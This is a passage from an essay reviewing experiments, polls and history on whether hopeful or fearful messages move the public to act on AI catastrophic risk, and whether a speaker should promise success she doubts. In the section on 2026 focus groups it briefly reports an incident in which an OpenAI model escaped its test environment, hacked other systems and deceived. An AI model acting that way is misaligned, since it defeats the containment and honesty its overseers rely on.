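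Both letters increased parents' empathy for people in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity, and the donation rate was 3 to 4 percentage points higher with the letters, a difference that could be due to chance.

The letters did not make parents more hopeful or more afraid, so the experiment shows only that one strong emotion, empathy, didn't lead to more action. But both letters made the good future seem less likely than the factual report did. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that describing two contrasting futures in one message may make the better one look harder to achieve. A speaker who describes a wonderful future with safe AI could also make that future seem less likely.

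The groups may not be fully comparable. The analysis included only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, and more of them came from the factual report group (659) than from either letter group (515 and 480). Parents who persisted with the letters may have differed from those who gave up.

### When hope helps

Chapman, Lickel and Markowitz (2017), in *Reassessing emotion in climate change communication*, object to both sides of this debate treating emotions as "simple levers to be pulled" by communicators. They argue that emotions are part of a feedback system that people use to decide how to respond to a difficult problem.

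A hiker who fears missing the last bus will walk faster. When she sees that she is gaining time, she may feel hopeful and either keep up her pace or slow down. Her choice depends on whether she thinks she is gaining time because of her pace or had plenty of time anyway. Someone who wanted her to hurry would need to influence that judgment, and making her more hopeful might not do so.

On this view, hope should help most when listeners accept that the danger is serious, are close to giving up, and become hopeful about something they can do. Some of the Harvard audience may fit this description. Hope should help least when listeners already assume that someone else will deal with AI, because a cheerful ending would confirm that belief. This view fits the surveys and Hornsey and Fielding's experiment, though no experiment in Geiger's meta-analysis included enough committed activists to compare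 them with the general public.

The colleague therefore has little reason to want a hopeful tone for its own sake. If his line persuades people to write letters, it will probably do so because they believe its claim about the effect of acting, and the researcher doubts that claim.

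## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on warnings about AI than about climate change, and the early ones mostly tested whether a warning makes people more worried. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, showed 500 people a news article or video about existential risk from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. But everyone saw a warning and answered the same question before and after it, so some may have raised their estimates because they guessed what the study was testing.

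In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes reading about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The study relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed.

The survey at the Harvard talk had no comparison group either, but it suggests that people who know little about the subject are easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so we can't tell from the answers whether people thought anyone could stop those companies, which is what the colleague worries about.

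### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Johanna Roniger came closest to testing the colleague's advice, in an experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI risk, and the fourth read none.

All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and moved on to hope, much as the colleague wants the researcher's talk to do.

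| What Roniger measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How high people thought the risk was | Highest after the fearful article, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher after every article than in the group that read none. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the three did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article had the strongest effect |
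| Intentions to look up the risks and talk about them | Slightly higher after the fearful article and the hopeful one than in the group that read none |

These results count against the strong efficacy hypothesis, because the fearful article made people more favourable to regulation, a pause and the subject itself.

One reason may be that few readers were terrified. Compared with reading nothing, reading the fearful article cut the share of people who rated the risk as extremely low by two thirds, but raised the share who rated it as extremely high only from 2% to 9%. Most of Roniger's readers may never have reached Witte's critical point, where threat overtakes efficacy. Someone who left the researcher's talk thinking that humanity would probably lose control of AI might react differently.

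The mixed article did no better than the fearful one on any of these measures, and it raised perceived risk less. Support for a pause was higher among people who felt more afraid after reading and lower among those who felt more hopeful. Readers who learn about promising safety work may see less need for one.

The results on regulation give the colleague some support. Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation more on average, which Roniger attributed at least partly to their thinking regulation would be more effective and finding the article more credible. Feeling hopeful did not seem to explain the result, since people who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. This fits the pattern in climate research, where believing that something would work mattered more than feeling cheerful.

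However, Roniger asked people whether regulation works after they had read the article, rather than randomly assigning that belief. Someone who already likes the idea of a federal agency will probably say it would be effective. The belief also concerns only the last of the three questions about a letter, whether the policy would reduce the danger. A reader could be sure that it would and still think the government will ignore her letter.

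Like the health experiments, Roniger's did not test whether the hopeful claims were true or whether it mattered that the writer believed them.

### How much weight can Roniger's results bear?

Roniger used only one article for each tone. She wrote all three herself to keep them comparable, but acknowledged that they must have differed in other ways. For example, readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of their fear on how risky they thought AI was. A frightening article that people trusted more might have had a larger effect.

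Her groups were also too small to detect modest differences between the articles. For an experiment with *n* people in each group, the smallest effect it would detect four times out of five is roughly:

*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

If Roniger's groups were equal, each had 300 people, and the smallest difference she could reliably detect between two groups was a *d* of about 0.23. If hope affects support for AI regulation as little as it affected engagement in Geiger's climate experiments (0.08), she would probably have missed the effect. Her failure to find significant differences among the three articles therefore doesn't show that they worked equally well.

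Roniger also measured many outcomes, which increases the chance of a false positive. At the usual significance threshold, a test for an effect that doesn't exist gives a positive result one time in 20, so 20 independent tests of this kind would have a 64% chance of giving at least one. Roniger has said that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. She called some of her findings "rather exploratory" and said it was hard to base solid recommendations on them.

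Roniger did not measure behaviour. Participants said that they supported a pause, or that they intended to talk about AI in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they acted on this. The debate was also new. Roniger took her questions about regulation and the pause from polls in 2023, when few people had settled views. At around that time, the Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind Georgiadis's study, asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and more than 90% did not mention AI. By September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two survey questions differ, but an article that was news to Roniger's readers might contain little that is new to readers in 2026.

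Roniger also noticed that Republicans tended to see a higher risk from AI than others did but to support regulation less. They may have believed that AI was dangerous but doubted that regulation would help. A more frightening article would do little to persuade such readers, and a hopeful one that relied on regulation might do no better.

### Extinction or jobs?

To learn which AI dangers to talk about, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

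Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for mobilising the public, which is a stronger claim than their method can support. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They showed each person four messages at a time, asked which were the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. This technique, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, is good for ranking messages because people can't rate everything highly, but it can't show whether any of the messages would lead to action.

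Suppose that 4 out of every 100 people would write to their representative without reading anything, and that four messages would raise this to 9, 8, 7 and 6. If people's choices between the messages matched these effects, the fourth message would always rank last, even though it increased the number of letters by half. The ranking would be the same if the best message had no effect and the others discouraged people from writing.

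Some of their other evidence suggests that the most compelling theme may not lead to much political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining is danger control in Witte's terms, but it puts no pressure on a government.

The experiment also didn't vary efficacy. Trippenbach and colleagues compared tactics as well as themes, and found that for jobs and children, stating the risk worked better than appealing to a consensus, pointing to other people's support or telling a vivid story. None of these tactics was to tell people that action would work, so the results can't show whether an extinction message came last because people found it remote and implausible or because they saw nothing they could do about it.

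Trippenbach and colleagues favour explanations of the first kind. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt the claim about death, since it found no sign that fear appeals backfire when they mention death.

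*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those about large numbers of people. A lack of vividness may therefore be part of the problem with warning that everyone will die, since the speaker has no obvious individual to describe.

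Communicators could respond to these findings by discussing only nearer harms, or by discussing extinction as well. Some people object to discussing both because they fear that dramatic warnings distract the public from problems AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

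Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about existential risk did not distract people from the immediate harms, which most people worried about more. The researcher could therefore mention lost jobs in her talk without giving up her warning. Headlines about the possible benefits of AI differ from the hopeful framing the colleague has in mind, which is that people can prevent AI from doing harm.

### Focus groups in 2026

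In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, goes on to catastrophic risks and ends with specific policies, including a duty to report dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis.

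The July message supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed them as scaremongering.

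Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The August script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction. But the groups suggest that some audiences may fail to respond because they don't believe the warning. For them, the researcher would do better to add a true example than a promise.

Every version of the message included policies, so the tests can't show what effect including them had. Participants supported the policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. This fits poorly with the EPPM, in which people who feel no threat have no reason to consider a remedy. However, the unworried participants may have wanted the policies for other reasons, such as protecting children.

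Participants also differed in why they doubted the policies would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The message "We can fix this if you act" doesn't address any of these doubts. Explaining how inspectors would check China's compliance might address the worry about China, and the researcher could truthfully offer that explanation if she thought the inspections would work.

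### Do people feel powerless about AI?

The colleague assumes that people who hear a bleak talk will feel helpless. Polls suggest that many Americans already doubt that the government or companies can handle AI well. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. A smaller majority, 59%, had little or no confidence that American companies could develop it responsibly.

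RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in 2026 were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI. This small difference may be sampling error. Three years of news about AI seem to have changed this belief very little, so a message's closing line might not change it much either.

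Putting these results beside the Quinnipiac poll gives a rough idea of how many people are both worried and doubtful. If 73% are concerned about human survival and 67% have little confidence in government regulation, the two groups must overlap by at least 40% of the population:

73 + 67 − 100 = 40

The polls sampled different people at different times, so this is only an approximation. But it suggests that many people take the threat seriously and doubt the remedy, and they are the audience the colleague has in mind.

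The EPPM predicts that such people will tend to avoid the subject or deny the danger, but most Americans still want something done. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. By the same arithmetic, at least 53% would both support such standards and have little confidence in government regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten think the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

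People can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue, though. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Both Democrats and Republicans thought the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but AI came last when voters said which of 13 issues they cared about. Witte might see the low ranking as avoidance by people who feel powerless. It could also mean that voters worry more about rent and hospital bills, or that they think a catastrophe is possible but remote.

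Few pollsters have asked people whether their own actions could make a difference. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. But people who feel this way because their employer has bought a chatbot could still believe that voters can force governments to agree to a treaty. In Britain, *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,774 adults and on focus groups, quotes a former teacher saying of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Her remark is closer to the helplessness the colleague fears, but it also sounds resentful, and resentment can move people to act.

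Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports that Americans have little confidence in either political party to manage AI. If the researcher's listeners share this view, they have reason to doubt that writing to a politician from either party would help. This lack of confidence might also lead a politician to take up the issue to gain an advantage, and the researcher could say so if she believed it.

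### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests premise 3, that the findings about efficacy and fear hold for warnings about AI catastrophe. A test would need to vary threat and efficacy separately, as in the six studies that Peters and colleagues analysed.

Roniger's study looks a little like such an experiment, since its four groups read fearful material, hopeful material, both or neither. But the hopeful article also explained that AI could cause a catastrophe, so no group read about a remedy without also reading about a serious threat. Her articles also changed the emotional tone and the information about what could be done at the same time.

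*Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* applies Witte's model to AI and predicts that policymakers who see a severe danger but doubt their tools will put off decisions or settle for rhetoric. It presents no data on whether they do. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that considered the role of "collective scientific efficacy", but they dealt with support for beneficial AI, not warnings.

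A suitable experiment could use the six combinations in this table, plus a seventh group that reads nothing about AI. Each letter stands for the percentage of that group who later write to their representative.

| Ending | Mild article about AI | Frightening article about AI |
|---|---|---|
| No efficacy statement | A | B |
| Modest: "We may well fail, but a treaty would make us safer, and a large campaign would improve our chances of getting one." | C | D |
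| Bold: "We can fix this if you act." | E | F |

The strong efficacy hypothesis predicts that B will be lower than the percentage in the group that read nothing. The weak hypothesis predicts only that B will be lower than D and F. The EPPM also predicts a positive interaction:

interaction = (F − E) − (B − A)

Suppose that A is 10%, B is 12%, E is 11% and F is 20%. The frightening article adds two percentage points without an efficacy statement (B − A) and nine with the bold ending (F − E), so the interaction is seven points. Under the rival additive model, in which the effects of threat and efficacy add up, the interaction would be zero.

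Comparing D with F would matter most to the researcher. She could deliver the modest ending honestly, so if it produced as many letters as the bold one, premise 4 would be false and she would not need a claim she doubts. If F produced many more letters than D, the colleague would have the evidence he now lacks.

People in groups A and B should read nothing about remedies, whereas many low-efficacy groups in health experiments read something discouraging. Each combination should use several articles, so that the result doesn't depend on how well one of them is written. The experimenters should ask readers separately whether one letter affects the campaign, whether the campaign could win a treaty, and whether the treaty would reduce the danger. They should also count real letters, as Goldwert and colleagues did, and contact people again some weeks later.

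The experiment would need to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.16, the size Goldwert and colleagues found for political advocacy, would take about 610 people per group in a two-group comparison. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 1,200 per group, or more than 8,000 across all seven groups. The gap between the modest and the bold ending could easily be half that size, which would quadruple the number of people needed. Samples this large are feasible, since Goldwert and colleagues recruited more than 31,000 people.

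Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Experimenters who did would face a small version of the researcher's problem, because they would be telling thousands of participants that people can fix this if they act, and they might not believe it. They could avoid making the claim themselves by quoting someone who believes it, such as Wiblin.

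## What happens when reassuring claims turn out to be wrong?

Suppose the researcher gives her talk to two similar audiences. She ends the first talk with "We can fix this if you act", and 20 of every 100 listeners write to their representative. She ends the second with a modest, truthful account of what letters can do, and 16 of every 100 write. A year later there is still no treaty, and she asks both audiences to write again. Many of the people she promised success feel let down, and only 9 in 100 write. In the other audience, 15 in 100 do. Over both rounds, the modest ending has produced 31 letters per 100 listeners, and the promise of success has produced 29.

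These numbers are invented, but if people did behave this way, a typical fear appeal experiment would not detect it. Experimenters usually show people one message, ask about their intentions a few minutes later and don't follow up. They would record 20 against 16 and conclude that the bold ending worked better. Following people for longer would often not help, because many of these messages recommend things that do work, such as vaccines and condoms, so events would seldom contradict them. The effect sizes for efficacy statements therefore measure the benefit of a claim while people believe it, but not the harm if they stop believing it.

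### Teaching Americans to "beat the bomb"

In the 1950s the United States government told its citizens that they could survive a nuclear war if they prepared for one. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Guy Oakes, 1993) traces this message to nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing a Soviet attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat was credible only if Americans would accept the risk of nuclear war. Officials believed people would accept that risk only if they expected to survive and return to normal life. Civil defence, the programme for protecting civilians from attack, was supposed to convince them that they would.

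In 1952 a group of universities completed Project East River, a study of civil defence for the government. The researchers warned that an attack would do far more damage than the public or many officials realised, and that the size of the problem produced a feeling of futility. They proposed dividing the problem into parts small enough for someone to do something useful about each.

The Federal Civil Defense Administration was already promoting this approach. In 1952 it sent three convoys of trucks to about 70 cities with films and models of an atomic attack, and 1.1 million people saw them. Advertisements promised to show visitors what atomic warfare was really like and how they could "beat the bomb". The campaign was a fear appeal that combined a severe threat with a strong efficacy message, forty years before Witte published her theory.

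From 1954 the government also rehearsed for a nuclear attack every summer, in Operation Alert. The 1955 scenario assumed 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. President Eisenhower and about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for secret sites, while the White House controlled all the news from a press centre in Virginia. Television executives wanted to broadcast the President's conversations with the other sites because they thought this would be "most reassuring to the American people".

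### What officials believed

According to Oakes, senior officials still had confidence in civil defence in 1953 and 1954, but lost it through the 1955 exercise. In the minutes of the Cabinet meeting on the exercise's last day, Eisenhower warns that the "ordinary processes by which we run this country will simply not work" after an attack like the one simulated. He expected to have to govern the survivors as one big, regimented camp. He also thought the exercise was too optimistic, because it assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only once.

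In January 1956 Eisenhower wrote in his diary about a report on an imagined war that July. In the scenario, the attack wiped out the federal government and left 65% of the population needing medical care, which most would not get. A month's warning made little difference to the losses. He noted that the damage depended less on American "defense arrangements" than on how many atomic weapons the Soviet Union had.

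The public campaign continued anyway. In the July 1956 exercise, 97 imaginary hydrogen bombs exploded over 52 cities. Staff at a hospital in Canton, Ohio, evacuated 270 volunteers posing as patients, some of them scouts, and the city's civil defence director was delighted at how smoothly it went. Oakes's *Mobilizing for World War III* describes a later television series, *Retrospect*, which presented radioactive fallout as a kind of household dust that families could clean up. The series imagined a strike on a single city, although government planners expected hundreds of bombs to fall on scores of cities.

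Before 1955, officials who made the reassuring claim may simply have been overconfident. Afterwards, the White House promoted the same claim even though the President himself seems to have doubted it, which made it an unsupported efficacy claim.

Controlling fear was part of the plan. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi reports that the physician Frank Fremont-Smith considered the country "relatively ripe" for panic. In its description of Oakes's 1994 book, *The Imaginary War*, the bookseller Akademika calls civil defence "a system of emotional management designed to control fear" and says national security officials knew they could not protect Americans from a real attack. The Cabinet minutes and diary support that claim about officials for the years after 1955, but not for the start of the campaign. The government also wanted to alarm people, and built its travelling exhibition to do so.

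### Would sheltering have saved lives?

The best defence of the advice is that some of it would have worked. In the 1955 scenario the dead and injured came to about 15 million out of 165 million people, so most of the population survived the explosions unhurt. Many of them would then have faced fallout, which planners began to include in their casualty estimates only in 1956. The radiation from fallout drops to about a tenth of its level each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold:

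1 hour → 7 hours → 49 hours → 343 hours (about two weeks)

After two weeks the radiation level is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. A family who spent those two weeks behind thick walls could have avoided most of the radiation, provided they were far enough from the blast and no more bombs fell.

Oakes replies that civil defence assumed the social order it was supposed to restore. For example, a government booklet recommended hot showers to wash off contamination. A shower needs running water, which needs a working plant, which needs staff who have survived, can get to work and are willing to leave their families. He argues that if all that was still in place, the country had already survived.

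This is a strong objection to the claim that normal life would resume, but a weaker one to the advice to take shelter, since a family with bottled water could stay in a cellar without a working water supply. Eisenhower's remarks are also mostly about whether anyone could govern the country or limit the total damage, and they don't settle whether a shelter would improve one family's chances.

The government could therefore have told people, truthfully, that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and that shelter would save some of them. The instructions would have been the same and might have saved as many lives. But the government exaggerated to persuade Americans that nuclear war was a tolerable risk, and the truthful message would have done less to persuade them of that.

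The attack never came, so the case can't show how people react when they discover that a reassuring claim is false. Oakes observes that popular culture and scholars now generally treat the films as comic. But people laugh at many old films, and nobody measured how much this campaign reduced trust.

### What does candour cost, and what does it protect?

Experiments with messages about COVID-19 vaccines come closer to answering this question. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested such messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some messages openly described a vaccine's good or bad features, while others were vague and reassuring.

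In experiments, openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing. It also reduced trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen says openness "ensures long-term trust". That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiments measured trust only around the time people read the messages.

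Other researchers have found that candour does not reduce trust at first. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared a balanced message about the evidence on COVID-19 vaccines with one written to persuade. British adults found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy, according to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

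The difference may lie in what the speaker was candid about. Petersen's team disclosed bad news about the vaccine itself, which gave people a good reason to want it less. The researcher would also be disclosing bad news, that a huge campaign would lower the risk by only five percentage points, so she should probably expect fewer letters as a result.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. In one version, the official confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective, said there was a very good chance it would work for the listener, and promised that restrictions would end. In the other, the official put its effectiveness at 50% to 70%, explained that the data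 didn't allow a more precise figure, and said restrictions might end.

At first the two groups were equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated. Then everyone read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was about 40% effective. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident official (*d* = 0.34). About 63 of 100 people who had heard the cautious official would then trust him more than the median person in the other group trusted the confident one. Yet the cautious official had also been wrong, since 40% was below his range.

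Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, ran a larger experiment with the same two stages. They had noticed that most research on communicating uncertainty used "one-shot" studies, which can measure the immediate downside of admitting uncertainty but not any later benefit. In one study they mention, by Kreps and Kriner (2020), people reacted badly to news that COVID-19 deaths were worse than an earlier estimate, but the study could not show whether they would have minded less if the estimate had come with a range.

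Stedtnitz and her colleagues gave 2,165 people in Britain an estimate of a vaccine's safety or effectiveness, either as a single figure or with a range around it. The range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. Everyone in the main comparison then received worse figures, at the pessimistic end of the range. When the figures were about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were now more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen the single figure. The difference was similar for safety but could have been due to chance.

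The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed 1,600 people in Britain a central bank's inflation forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, which adds shaded bands for other likely outcomes. The single line had slightly more influence on people's expectations at first. When the forecast proved wrong, the single line's influence fell sharply, and by more than the fan chart's. A new forecast from the bank restored only part of the lost influence.

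These results support the researcher's caution, but participants saw the correction minutes after the claim rather than years later, and those in the vaccine experiments were reading about hypothetical products. Batteux and colleagues also cite a study of geological forecasts that found no evidence that admitting uncertainty protects a forecaster's credibility.

Expressing doubt does not always earn trust either. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that studies "have not ruled out" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment in which people who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier and trusted the CDC less. In the same text, the CDC also accused health authorities of ignoring evidence, which may have reduced trust by itself. But the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based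 communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), which reports the same research, shows the danger of expressing more doubt than the evidence warrants.

### Masks, and two kinds of reversal

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials in the United States and Canada advised the public not to wear masks. Within months they were recommending masks. Unlike in the civil defence case, officials had played down a remedy instead of exaggerating it.

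Two explanations for the change could both be partly true. One is that the evidence changed. Scientists had thought that people without symptoms might not spread the virus, and when they learned otherwise, people who felt well had a reason to wear masks. Theresa Tam, Canada's chief public health officer, defended changes in advice by saying that "the science is evolving". The other explanation is that officials shaped their advice to save scarce masks for hospitals.

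An official who doubts that masks help, says so, and later changes her mind has made an honest mistake. But if she thinks masks help and denies it to save them for nurses, she is telling people something she doesn't believe in order to change their behaviour. She could instead say that masks work and that nurses need them more.

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, studied how people react to reversals in public health guidance. In an experiment with 1,399 Americans, they reminded some participants that guidance on masks and other precautions had changed, and stressed to others how consistent it had been. Half of each group first read a 98-word explanation of why scientific advice changes as evidence improves. The table shows how trustworthy participants then considered public health authorities, on a scale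 from 1 to 7.

| | Reminded of consistent advice | Reminded of changed advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Explanation first | 4.98 | 5.08 |

Reminders of change reduced trust when they came without the explanation, but made no significant difference when it was included. An honest official can therefore limit the damage by explaining that the evidence has changed, although some people will still be suspicious. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* reports that when official guidance changes, people online present the change as proof that earlier statements were "lies".

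If the researcher followed her colleague's advice, she would be like the second kind of official. If she promised success and later had to take it back, she could not truthfully say that new evidence had changed her mind, because she had doubted the promise when she made it. Her listeners might still believe that explanation, since they can't know what she thought at the time, but it would be a further deception.

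### Three possible costs for an AI campaign

The researcher's listeners would be more likely to discover that her promise was false before an AI catastrophe than after one, since the catastrophe would leave nobody alive. They could find out because years of letters had produced no treaty, or because someone had published her private estimate of how little a campaign would achieve. The table lists three harms that could follow. None of the experiments on AI messages described earlier measured any of them.

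| Cost | How it could arise | Evidence from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust in the speaker | Listeners discount her next warning | Experiments on vaccines and inflation forecasts |
| Effort spent on an ineffective response | People write letters when something else would help more | Historical examples, such as civil defence |
| Discouragement | Supporters give up when no treaty comes | Indirect, from intentions to have a vaccine |

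Loss of trust is the best-documented consequence, and it may extend to people who didn't make the claim. In April 2020 Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths. Participants who were reminded of President Trump's earlier statements playing down the virus trusted the government less and were less likely to revise their own estimates in line with the projection. Gretton and colleagues point out that these people may have been reacting to the original statements rather than to the inconsistency. Either way, the CDC lost influence because of something the President had said. If a well-known speaker on AI made promises she didn't believe, others who had been careful might lose influence in the same way.

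Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of them complained that key information was missing, but even more complained that they couldn't understand what they heard. People may also blame officials for doubts they already had.

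This evidence probably understates the damage a leaked estimate would do. The officials and bankers in these experiments had simply been wrong, and nobody told participants that these speakers had privately doubted their own claims. People are usually less forgiving of a speaker who misled them on purpose, though we can only guess how much less with AI.

The harm from wasted effort depends on what people would otherwise have done. Civil defence planners sought 15 million volunteers, who might have spent the time on something more useful. The belief that shelters worked may also have weakened demands for arms control, since it made nuclear war seem easier to bear. In the researcher's case, the harm would be large if her listeners wrote letters instead of joining a campaign with a better chance of success, and close to zero if they would otherwise have watched television.

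Batteux and colleagues come closest to measuring discouragement. When people learned that the vaccine was less effective than the official had said, those who had heard the confident version lost more willingness to have it (*d* = 0.34), although both groups had learned the same fact. By the end, however, the gap in willingness between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Batteux and colleagues also describe a study of investors who lost trust in overconfident forecasters but did not withdraw their money. The researcher's supporters might likewise stop believing her but keep writing letters, especially if they had joined out of a sense of duty, as some of the climate marchers in Marlon's interviews had.

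How much harm wrong reassuring claims do also depends on how long the campaign has to last. If governments will make the crucial decisions within months, disappointed listeners will have little time to lose interest, and the campaign could end before anyone tests a bold promise. But if a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and longer to enforce, the researcher will have to go back to the same people many times.

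## What can a doubtful speaker truthfully say?

The researcher can say several encouraging things besides "We can fix this if you act" without claiming more than she believes. Premise 4 is that nothing she could truthfully say would do as well as that line, and her colleague seems to assume that the only alternative is to leave people with nothing.

| Kind of statement | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
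| How to take a step | "There's a letter on your chair with your representative's address on it. Finish it at breakfast tomorrow." |
| What a step achieves short of averting catastrophe | "Fifty letters would show your representative that voters here care about this." |
| A conditional claim | "If enough governments agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, this would slow development." |
| A low but stated probability | "Even with a very large campaign, I'd put the chance of a treaty at one in four." |
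| Someone else's more hopeful view | "Rob Wiblin thinks the public could stop this race. I'm less hopeful than he is." |
| Doubt, with a reason to act anyway | "We'll probably fail. I'm still writing, because a small chance of saving everyone is worth ten minutes." |

### A map and a plan

The best-known evidence for the first kind of statement is the tetanus experiment by Leventhal and colleagues. Some students read a frightening message about tetanus, and some received a specific plan for getting vaccinated, which included a map showing where to go. Fear improved students' attitudes to the vaccine and strengthened their intentions, but those with a plan were more likely to actually get it. Yarnold (2016), in *CTA vs. Not Chi-Square*, gives the numbers who were vaccinated:

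| | Specific plan | No specific plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening message | 8 of 29 | 1 of 30 |
| No frightening message | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |

The plan had no effect on students who hadn't read about the danger, and the warning had almost no effect on students without a plan. Making the warning more frightening didn't lead to more vaccinations, although some fear seemed to be necessary.

Only nine students got vaccinated, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The students also probably believed the vaccine worked. A map helps someone who wants to be vaccinated and hasn't got round to it, but it wouldn't persuade a listener who thinks letters are useless.

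Later research suggests why plans help. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports that about half of the people who intend to do something for their health don't do it. Many forget. In one study, 70% of the women who had meant to examine their breasts but hadn't done so said they had forgotten. An implementation intention is a plan that links an action to a particular moment, such as "If I've finished breakfast, I'll write the letter."

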